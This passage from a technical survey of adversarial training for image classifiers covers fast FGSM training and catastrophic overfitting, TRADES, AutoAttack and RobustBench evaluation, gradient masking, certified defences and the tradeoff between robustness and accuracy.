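Wong and colleagues found a simple remedy by studying "free" adversarial training, a faster method that updates the perturbation and the parameters from the same gradient computation. Free training produces models that are robust to PGD even though each of its steps is an FGSM step. It also starts each attack from the perturbation left over from the previous batch. There was no reason to expect a perturbation made for other images to be a useful starting point, so they guessed that any nonzero start would work. They tested this on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, changing only the FGSM step's starting point and size.

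| Starting perturbation | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Left over from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

In both failures, the network never trains on pixel changes of intermediate size. A step from zero changes every pixel value by exactly 8/255 unless its gradient is zero. A step of 16/255 from a random start always reaches or passes the edge of the budget, and clipping then sets the change to exactly 8/255. Wong and colleagues conclude that training examples need to span the whole norm ball.

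The table is not conclusive, because the successful versions also used smaller perturbations. With a random start and a step of 8/255, the average change to a pixel value is only 6/255. Later work suggests that smaller changes are not essential. N-FGSM, a 2022 extension of the method, draws its noise from a range wider than the budget. *SORA* (2026) explains that N-FGSM also omits the clipping.

To check that the robustness was real, Wong and colleagues used Tjeng and colleagues' exact solver on small MNIST networks. At ε = 0.1, the proven robust accuracy was 96.8% after FGSM training with random starts and 96.7% after PGD training. They describe the two methods as equally effective. This slightly overstates FGSM's performance on CIFAR-10, where seven-step PGD training with the same speed-up techniques did better, reaching 50.7% robust accuracy.

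A random start also doesn't always prevent the collapse. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) ran each of more than 20 fast methods three times on CIFAR-10 under the same conditions. The standard deviation of accuracy under AutoAttack across runs was 5.3 percentage points for FGSM with random starts and 0.4 for N-FGSM.

### Regularisers and the cause of the collapse

Adding a penalty to the loss can also prevent the collapse. GradAlign, one of the methods in the benchmark, penalises the network when the input gradients at neighbouring points have different directions. If the gradients all pointed in the same direction, one FGSM step would find the worst perturbation, as it does for a linear classifier.

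*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that, before the collapse, the attack lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. The paper proposes a different penalty, which discourages the network from producing more of these abnormal examples and adds little computation.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data and the network learns to respond to it instead of the rest of the image. In this comparison, the FGSM perturbation acts as the planted pattern.

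Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the network's parameters. He retrained a network with plain FGSM and saved a copy every 100 batches. Between two successive copies, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so perturbations that had pointed in similar directions became unrelated. After the collapse, the network's accuracy under three-step PGD was 86%, so even that attack failed to reveal the problem.

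Pan also saved a running average of the parameters, which kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout. Along a straight line from this average to the collapsed parameters, robustness fell by 69–77% of its initial value, but the training loss never changed by more than 7.5%. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to reverse the collapse. This is compatible with the backdoor account, since a network that uses the perturbation to predict the label would also have a low training loss.

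Pan monitors accuracy under PGD on held-out images and resets the parameters to their running average if that accuracy drops more than 8 points below its best value. He applied this safeguard to a stronger one-step method that had collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs, and none of the four runs with the safeguard collapsed. The evidence for the safeguard is limited because it was triggered in only one of those runs. When Pan repeated that run with a threshold of 10 points, the reset came one epoch later and failed, leaving 7.9% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of 50.6%. Resetting also fails for plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts too.

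### TRADES

The min-max objective treats every error under attack alike. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate errors that the classifier makes without any attack from those that the attacker causes:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Reducing the clean error can increase the boundary error, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a line divided into segments of length ε that alternate between the two classes. A perfect classifier has no clean error, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring segment, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a clean error of 50% and a robust error of 50%.

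Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term. Let q(x) be the network's confidences for all the classes. The objective is

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over allowed δ of D(q(x), q(x + δ)) ]

D measures how much the two sets of confidences differ. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives D as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets are identical. The first term rewards accuracy on unaltered images, the second rewards stability whether or not the network's answer is right, and β sets the balance between them.

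In the two-input example, the attack lowers the confidence in the correct class from 0.55 to 0.475. The accuracy term is 0.598 and D is 0.011, so even with a β of 6, βD adds only 0.067 to the loss. D depends on how far the confidences move, not on whether the label flips, so most of the pressure to move away from the boundary comes from the accuracy term in this example.

The training loop is nearly the same as before, except that PGD now looks for the perturbation that changes the network's output the most, instead of the one with the highest loss. PGD can't start from the original image, because D and its gradient are both zero there. TRADES therefore first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.

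Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-class version of this objective is an upper bound on the difference between the robust error and the lowest possible clean error. They also prove that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every data distribution. The version for many classes is a heuristic based on the same idea and uses PGD to approximate the maximum.

Changing β has the predicted effect. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, at ε = 0.1, the same change raised accuracy under PGD by 4.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by only about a quarter of a point. If β is extremely large, the best solution is again to give every image the same answer.

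### Extra data and weight averaging

Zhang and colleagues point out that unlabelled images can help to estimate the stability term, because it does not use the correct label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* describes robust self-training, which uses such images in both terms. An ordinary network learns from the labelled images, then labels the extra ones. A second network trains on both sets with the TRADES objective or with PGD examples.

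Researchers have since turned to images made by generative models. According to Pan and Yao, the leading robust models increasingly rely on hundreds of millions of generated images, thousands of times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. Pan and Yao warn that using so many images blurs the line between training and test data, which could make robustness scores too optimistic. Their benchmark allows no extra data, so it cannot be used to measure how much these images help.

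It does show the effect of weight averaging. This method keeps a second copy of the parameters and updates it after every training step:

θ_avg ← 0.9995 · θ_avg + 0.0005 · θ

The copy averages the network's weights over roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. It doesn't affect training, and researchers use it as the finished network. In the benchmark, averaging raised the accuracy of a PGD-trained network under AutoAttack from 44.3% to 50.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 82.4%.

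The next table lists the settings Pan and Yao used for CIFAR-10 in 2026. They are a standard recipe without extra data. The highest-scoring models also use larger networks and longer training.

| Part of the recipe | Setting |
|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 |
| Length of training | 100 passes through the data |
| Changes to the images before the attack | random crops and horizontal flips |
| Label smoothing | spreads 40% of the target confidence over the classes |
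| Weight averaging | decay rate of 0.9995 |
| Choice of final network | highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images |

One-step methods now borrow from all of this earlier work. The method that Pan protected with resets starts from a random point and takes one FGSM step. Its loss combines label-smoothed accuracy on the unaltered images with two penalties on the difference between the network's scores for the original and altered images, much as TRADES does. With weight averaging, it reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about the same as PGD training with averaging. Pan tested it himself and took the other methods' figures from the benchmark he co-wrote, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

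## How much robustness does adversarial training give, and how is it measured?

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 0.0% accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. In April 2026, the adversarially trained network at the top of the list had 73.71% accuracy at the same budget. Both figures come from running attacks, so they are upper bounds on the networks' true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack might lower the second.

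The next table shows how much measured robustness depends on the choice of attack. All figures are for the wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against seven-step PGD in 2017.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Seven-step PGD, computed on an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| Seven-step PGD, computed on another adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
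| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, 30 steps | 46.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Someone who tried only the first attack would have concluded that the network was almost immune. The lowest figure is the closest to the true robust accuracy, which might be lower still.

### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation and FGSM training seemed to work because they disrupted the gradients that attacks follow, without making the network robust. This fault is called gradient masking, and several other early defences had it too.

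*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes several ways this happens. A defence may include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding each pixel to one of a few levels. It may alter the image at random, so that a gradient computed for one random draw is wrong for the next. Or it may run a long iterative computation that makes the gradient too small or too large to use.

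An attacker can work around all of these. To get past the rounding step, the attacker runs the real defence forwards but computes the gradient as if the step were a smooth function, often one that leaves the image unchanged. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference, all said to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on disrupted gradients, and new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Researchers knew about gradient masking by then, and many had tried to test these thirteen defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed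 for one particular defence, but their attacks were too weak to expose the flaws.

Masking often leaves signs. For example, a black-box attack may succeed more often than a white-box one, or accuracy may stay above chance when the budget is large enough to turn every image grey. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, checks for masking before running its main attacks, partly by comparing white-box and black-box results.

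### AutoAttack

Designing an attack for every new defence takes a lot of time, and some research groups may do it better than others. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein therefore published AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Scionis and colleagues call it the de facto standard.

| Attack | How it searches |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss | takes PGD steps, and halves the step size and returns to the best point so far when progress stalls |
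| Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss | takes the same steps with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary | looks for the smallest perturbation by repeatedly treating the boundary as flat, much as DeepFool does |
| Square Attack | changes random square blocks of pixels and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients |

The DLR loss is a response to failures like defensive distillation. If the correct class y has the highest score, the loss is

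−(Z_y − Z₍₂₎) / (Z_y − Z₍₃₎)

where Z₍₂₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the second- and third-highest scores. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, it is −2/4, or −0.5. If a defence multiplies every score by 100, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, but the DLR loss is still −0.5 and still has a usable gradient. Square Attack covers cases where no loss would give a useful gradient.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones could not break, so fragile models are quick to test. In Scionis and colleagues' ℓ∞ tests on models held back for evaluation, AutoAttack used 192 network passes per image for a model with no robustness and 6,691 for one of the most robust.

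*RobustBench*, the leaderboard's paper, reports that rerunning published evaluations with AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy in almost every case. PGD and AutoAttack figures are therefore not directly comparable. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the difference at about one percentage point for a 40-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10. The gap can be larger, as some ImageNet results below show.

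### What AutoAttack misses

When a benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, defences can score well by stopping only those attacks. RobustBench's restrictions on which models it accepts are meant to prevent this. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and classify without running an optimisation loop. These rules correspond closely to the three kinds of masking that Athalye and colleagues described.

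The leaderboard also has two columns for robust accuracy. One gives the result under AutoAttack, and the other gives the lowest result anyone has reported, including results from attacks adapted to the model. The two are the same or nearly the same for most entries. The next table shows four exceptions, in which researchers added a component to an already robust network. The first three use MeanSparse, an operator that removes small variations in a feature around its average, and the last uses a block based on a differential equation.

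| Added component and dataset | Original network, best known | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential-equation block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each addition seemed to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but a better attack brought the measured robustness below that of the original network. For MeanSparse, the better attack was Auto-PGD with BPDA, which makes sense because MeanSparse replaces small variations with a constant, so its gradient there is zero. For the differential-equation block, perturbations computed on the original network were enough. These results remove the evidence that the additions help, but they don't prove that the additions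 make a network weaker, because both measurements are only upper bounds on robustness.

Which model ranks as the most robust depends on whether the ranking uses AutoAttack accuracy or the best-known robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from the leaderboard with ordinary ones and listed a MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. The robust accuracy comes from the AutoAttack column. By the best-known figures, the MeanSparse network is less robust than the network it was built from.

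Four defences at the bottom of the CIFAR-10 list, two of them published at major conferences, have at least 89% accuracy on clean images but less than 2% under AutoAttack.

### Measuring more than one budget

AutoAttack measures robust accuracy at a single perturbation budget, but the ranking of two models can depend on the budget. Scionis and colleagues instead use minimum-norm attacks, which estimate robust accuracy at every budget.

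They built ensembles from a pool of up to seven of these attacks. A program started with no attacks and repeatedly gave more passes through the network to whichever attack would improve the result most per extra pass, until it reached a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. They chose the ensembles using 17 models and tested them on 13 others.

At the standard ℓ2 budgets, the ensembles found at least as many errors as AutoAttack on all 13 test models. The largest ensemble lowered the average robust accuracy by 1.5 points. On one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble, so even the standard test can overestimate robust accuracy by several points. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, which the leaderboard's best-known results use, AutoAttack was still stronger by 0.2 points on average.

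The rankings were less stable than they look on a leaderboard, because they changed with the perturbation budget ε. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 models moved by at least five places. When they varied the ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places. They propose ranking models by the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget. This avoids choosing one ε, but it gives weight to budgets that may not matter for a particular use.

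Their attacks can also save computation. Running them for longer can only lower a defence's measured curve, so if a new defence already does worse after a short test than an old one does after a long test, the new one needs no further testing. But every attack in the pool uses gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool cannot fairly test defences that mask gradients. AutoAttack does include one attack that doesn't use gradients, Square Attack.

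### The record on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The 2017 paper's entry on RobustBench has 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is a better baseline for comparisons than the 45.8% the paper reported under 20-step PGD. The next table lists the best-known robust accuracy of some later entries at a perturbation size of about 8/255.

| Year | What the entry used | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
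| 2018 | PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | a larger network and extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images and a larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points between the 2018 and 2020 entries and by less than 8 points after that. The April 2026 copy of the leaderboard has no entries dated after 2024. This may be partly because fewer people submit models, so it is weak evidence that research has stalled.

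Most models score well below these top ones. In Bunzel's tables, the 98 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255 average 53.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of image but 100 classes, is much harder. The 38 models tested on it average 32.1% at the same budget, and the top entry on RobustBench scores 42.66%.

ImageNet researchers normally use a budget of 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so results on the two datasets can't be compared directly. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four strong models on the same random sample of 1,000 ImageNet images.

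| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

Even with 100 steps, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by 1.6 to 4.3 points. Swin-L's robust accuracy of 62.3% was measured on only 1,000 images, so sampling alone gives it a margin of error of about 3 points, and its lead over ConvNeXt-L could be due to chance. Bunzel reports an average robust accuracy of 46.7% across 30 ImageNet models.

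### Where the gains came from

Better training methods account for a large share of the progress. On RobustBench, WideResNet-34-10, a common network, scored 44.04% with the 2017 method. The best entry with the same network and no extra images of any kind, from 2022, scored 58.04%. Most record-setting papers changed several things at once, but some pairs of entries, like this one, come close to isolating one change.

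Extra photographs also helped, though by less. In one 2020 paper, adding images from outside CIFAR-10 to the training data raised the robust accuracy of the larger WideResNet-70-16 from 57.14% to 65.87%.

Larger networks are more robust, but the gains shrink as networks grow. A 2021 paper reports results for four networks trained with the same method and one million generated images. ResNet-18 reached 56.66% robust accuracy, WideResNet-28-10 reached 60.73% and WideResNet-70-16 reached 64.20%. The deeper WideResNet-106-16 gained another 0.38 points.

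The quality of generated images seems to matter as well as their number. WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10% robust accuracy with 100 million generated images in 2021, and 70.69% with half as many from a better generator in 2023. The two papers also trained differently, so the better generator may not explain the whole improvement.

Changes to the architecture have helped less on CIFAR-10. A redesigned version of WideResNet-70-16, also trained with 50 million generated images, gained 0.38 points. Architecture may matter more on ImageNet, where Singh, Croce and Hein found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) that small changes had a significant effect. The most important was replacing the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a short stack of convolutions.

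These gains do not simply add up, because each depends on the rest of the training setup. For example, more images help little if the network is too small to fit them.

### How far can more data and larger networks go?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict what happens if researchers keep scaling up. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using TRADES with ten-step PGD. Because of the attack, each training step took nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

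They also varied the quality of the images, which they measured with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). This compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value means a closer match. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = A / N^α + B · (1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E · (1 + FID)^ε

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other letters are fitted constants, including ε, which is not the perturbation budget here. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving the last one. More computation can't remove that term, but better images can reduce it to E.

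Image quality also affects how best to use more computation. With poor images (an FID of 35.5), the best use of ten times more computation was to make the network about 5.4 times larger and the dataset 1.9 times larger. With good images (an FID of 1.8), it was to make the network about 3.6 times larger and the dataset about 2.7 times larger.

Following these predictions, Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous best model with 20% less training computation. They then used 300 million generated images to train the network that now leads the leaderboard. Training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, a very large number for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

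The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues put at roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. This estimate extrapolates across about nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks and one training method, so the exact number is unreliable. The conclusion that scaling up this method alone is impractical is much safer, because it would hold even if the estimate were far too high. A more efficient method could reduce the computation needed, and Bartoldson and colleagues recommend looking for one.

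In a small study, people classified AutoAttack images that had fooled the paper's best network. The results suggest that people would label about 90% of the attacked test images correctly. On the remaining 10% or so, the perturbation had changed the image enough that the original label no longer fitted. In one example, people disagreed with the label "horse". The benchmark would count a classifier as wrong if it agreed with people on these images.

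If this estimate is right, the leading network is about 16 points short of human performance rather than 26, and more than a third of its errors under attack are on images with doubtful labels. The estimate also weakens the assumption that changes of 8/255 leave the true label unchanged. The labels may have become doubtful partly because the attack targeted a robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made to fool robust networks fooled people more easily than images made to fool ordinary ones. The human figure is an upper bound, since the attack searched for the network's errors rather than people's.

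### Certified defences

A certified defence gives a lower bound instead, by proving that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. Randomised smoothing, a widely used method, classifies many copies of an image with added Gaussian noise and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the network gives that answer with probability p > 1/2. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the result of the vote. The same formula gave the distance to a flat boundary in the discussion of random noise. It holds for the vote whatever shape the network's boundary has, because a flat boundary is the worst case. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the guaranteed distance is 0.58. In practice, the defender estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

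The guarantee is difficult to extend to the ℓ∞ budgets used above. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 permits perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. To cover that length, a network tested with σ = 0.5 would have to classify about 99.975% of the noisy copies the same way. More noise lowers the required percentage but makes the copies harder to recognise.

Other certified defences calculate limits on the network's outputs directly. RobustBench includes one such network from 2020, with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AutoAttack measured 32.64%, so the true value lies between those two figures. But the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The leaderboard focuses on defences tested by attack, so its one certified entry may not be the best that certification can do. The leading network's robust accuracy of 73.71% has no comparable proof, and a stronger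 attack could lower it.

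## What does adversarial training cost?

Adversarially trained classifiers usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary ones do. Papers on robust models report clean accuracy but seldom give an ordinary network's score for comparison, so the size of the loss is easy to overlook. Bunzel calculated the loss for 186 models on RobustBench by comparing each one's clean accuracy with several baselines, including the best and the median ordinary models on public leaderboards and an ordinary network with the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

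| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to median ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

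The right baseline depends on the question. A company choosing a model could deploy the best ordinary one, so the first gap is what it would give up by choosing an adversarially trained model. But that gap also includes the effects of better architectures and larger training sets, so an ordinary model with the same architecture is a better baseline for isolating the effect of adversarial training.

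For 94 models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network with the same architecture and used a related one, such as WideResNet-40-8 in place of the larger WideResNet-70-16. Exact matches exist for only 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 models, so the drop from 17.5 to 14.0 points may partly reflect which models remain. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models in the first row trained on extra data, which probably makes their gap look smaller than it is. Only two models beat their matched baseline, each by about 0.4 points.

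The leaderboard also includes models that aren't typical of adversarial training. The largest gap, 54.8 points, is for the certified network with 44.73% clean accuracy. The smallest gap on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 4.3 points, is for a model that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

Side-by-side tests in one laboratory avoid some of these problems. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that PGD training reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% to 83.5%. Clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 90.3% on Restricted ImageNet, with a budget of only 0.005, and did not fall on MNIST, with a budget of 0.1.

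### A problem in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, even with unlimited training data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also many weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that leans slightly towards y. With 10,000 weak features and a mean of 0.03y, the numbers are as follows:

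1. A single weak feature has the correct sign only 51.2% of the time.
2. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign gives the correct label 99.87% of the time.
3. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. The average now has a mean of −0.03y, and its sign is correct only 0.13% of the time.
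4. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

With ordinary training, a classifier relies on the weak features because they are more accurate. Adversarial training makes it rely on the strong feature instead, which lowers clean accuracy by nearly 5 points.

The conflict remains when a classifier combines the two kinds of feature. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, and the classifier mislabels at most 1% of all inputs, so it mislabels at most a fifth of that 5%. When the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones, the classifier must therefore follow the weak ones at least four times in five. The attack creates the same disagreement on the 95% of inputs where the strong feature is right. These altered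 inputs look exactly like unaltered inputs from the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier again follows the weak features at least four times in five, and its accuracy on them is at most a fifth. The remaining 5% of inputs add nothing to robust accuracy, because after the attack all their features point to the wrong label. Robust accuracy is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. For a classifier with 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%.

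Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern with linear classifiers on MNIST, where including more of the weakly predictive pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. They also found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when there are few training images, most clearly on MNIST. It then works like other methods that add altered copies of images to a small training set. But with the full datasets, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy.

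### Are photographs like this?

Yang and colleagues argue that they are not. In the problem above, the classes overlap, since almost any combination of features could come from either class. To see whether real classes overlap, the researchers measured the ℓ∞ distance between the two closest training images with different labels.

| Dataset | Usual budget ε in their tests | Smallest distance between classes |
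|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two figures leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. Every distance is more than 2ε, so an attacker who can change each image by at most ε cannot make two images with different labels identical.

Yang and colleagues then proved that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust if the classes are separated. This classifier gives each image the label of the class with the nearest member. If the classes are at least 2r apart, moving an image by less than r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so its label cannot change. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, or about 27/255.

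Building this classifier would require knowing every image that could belong to each class. Researchers have only a sample, and the training image nearest to a new photograph may well show an object from a different class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the sample, not the distribution it came from. Benchmark images are also tidier than those a deployed system would receive.

The two arguments are compatible, because a robust classifier can exist even if no one can learn it from the available data. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) prove this with a problem they adapt to the size of the training set. For 50,000 examples, each input has 22 strong features, each either +1 or −1, and one faint feature. An arbitrary fixed rule assigns a label to each of the 4.2 million combinations of strong features, and the sign of the faint feature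 always matches the label.

Inputs with different labels differ by 2 in at least one strong feature, so the classes are well separated and the rule is a perfect robust classifier. A learner can also reach 100% clean accuracy by reading the faint feature. But if an attacker sets the faint feature to zero, the learner needs the rule, and 50,000 examples reveal at most 1.2% of it. The learner can only guess the rest, so its robust accuracy averages less than 51%. Bubeck and colleagues used a faint feature in the same way, but their learner was limited by computation rather than data.

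CIFAR-10 seems to contain faint features of this kind. Prach and Lampert kept only the directions that account for a tiny part of the variation between images, and networks could still classify the resulting images accurately. A robust network cannot rely on those directions, so it loses accuracy unless it has learned other features to replace them. This could explain the loss of accuracy on photographs even if the perfect classifier of Yang and colleagues exists.

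Another possibility is that the classifiers are too simple. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) attribute this idea to Nakkiran, who proved that accuracy and robustness conflict for linear classifiers on one problem. They study two-class problems with no limit on the classifier's complexity. Under mild conditions, the decision boundary that is best under attack stays within a constant times √ε of the most accurate boundary, or a constant times ε if that boundary is smooth.

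Their guarantee for finite training sets requires a number of examples that grows like (1/ε)^(Cn), where n is the number of input values and C is between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, that is more than 10^6,900 examples, ignoring constant factors. That many are enough for the proof but may not be necessary, so the result is little guide to what is possible with real training sets.

### How much more data does robustness need?

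In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compare how many examples a classifier needs to be accurate with how many it needs to be robust. Their inputs have d values and come from two Gaussian classes centred at +v and −v, where v has length √d (about 55 for an input with 3,072 values, the size of a CIFAR-10 image). The noise in each value has standard deviation σ, which is at most a constant times d^(1/4).

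The learner multiplies each of its N examples by its label and uses the average as the weights w. Each weight is then the true value plus noise of size σ/√N. Even with a single example, the classifier can be 99% accurate on clean inputs, because the noise in thousands of weights mostly cancels out when it computes a score. An attacker can exploit all of that noise at once, since the attack lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁. While noise dominates the weights, the sizes are roughly

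score before the attack: d

reduction from the attack: 0.8 · εσd / √N

When σ is proportional to d^(1/4), the score stays positive only if N is at least a constant times ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no other learning method can do much better. If N is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, the expected robust error of any method is close to 50%.

However, when every input value is −1 or +1, robustness requires no more examples than accuracy, because a classifier can remove small perturbations by first rounding each value to −1 or +1. MNIST images are nearly black and white, which helps to explain why Mądry and colleagues' network learned thresholds and did so well on MNIST. Schmidt and colleagues also needed fewer MNIST images for robustness when they added a threshold layer.

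On CIFAR-10, a wide network classified attacked training images almost perfectly but labelled only 47% of attacked test images correctly. It had enough capacity to be robust on the training set, but that robustness did not carry over to new images, which is what would happen if the training set were too small.

The additional examples don't all need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) separates accuracy from stability under attack, much as TRADES does, so only the accuracy part needs labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues prove that, with enough unlabelled inputs, robust learning on the Gaussian problem can be almost as easy as ordinary learning. They also report better robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

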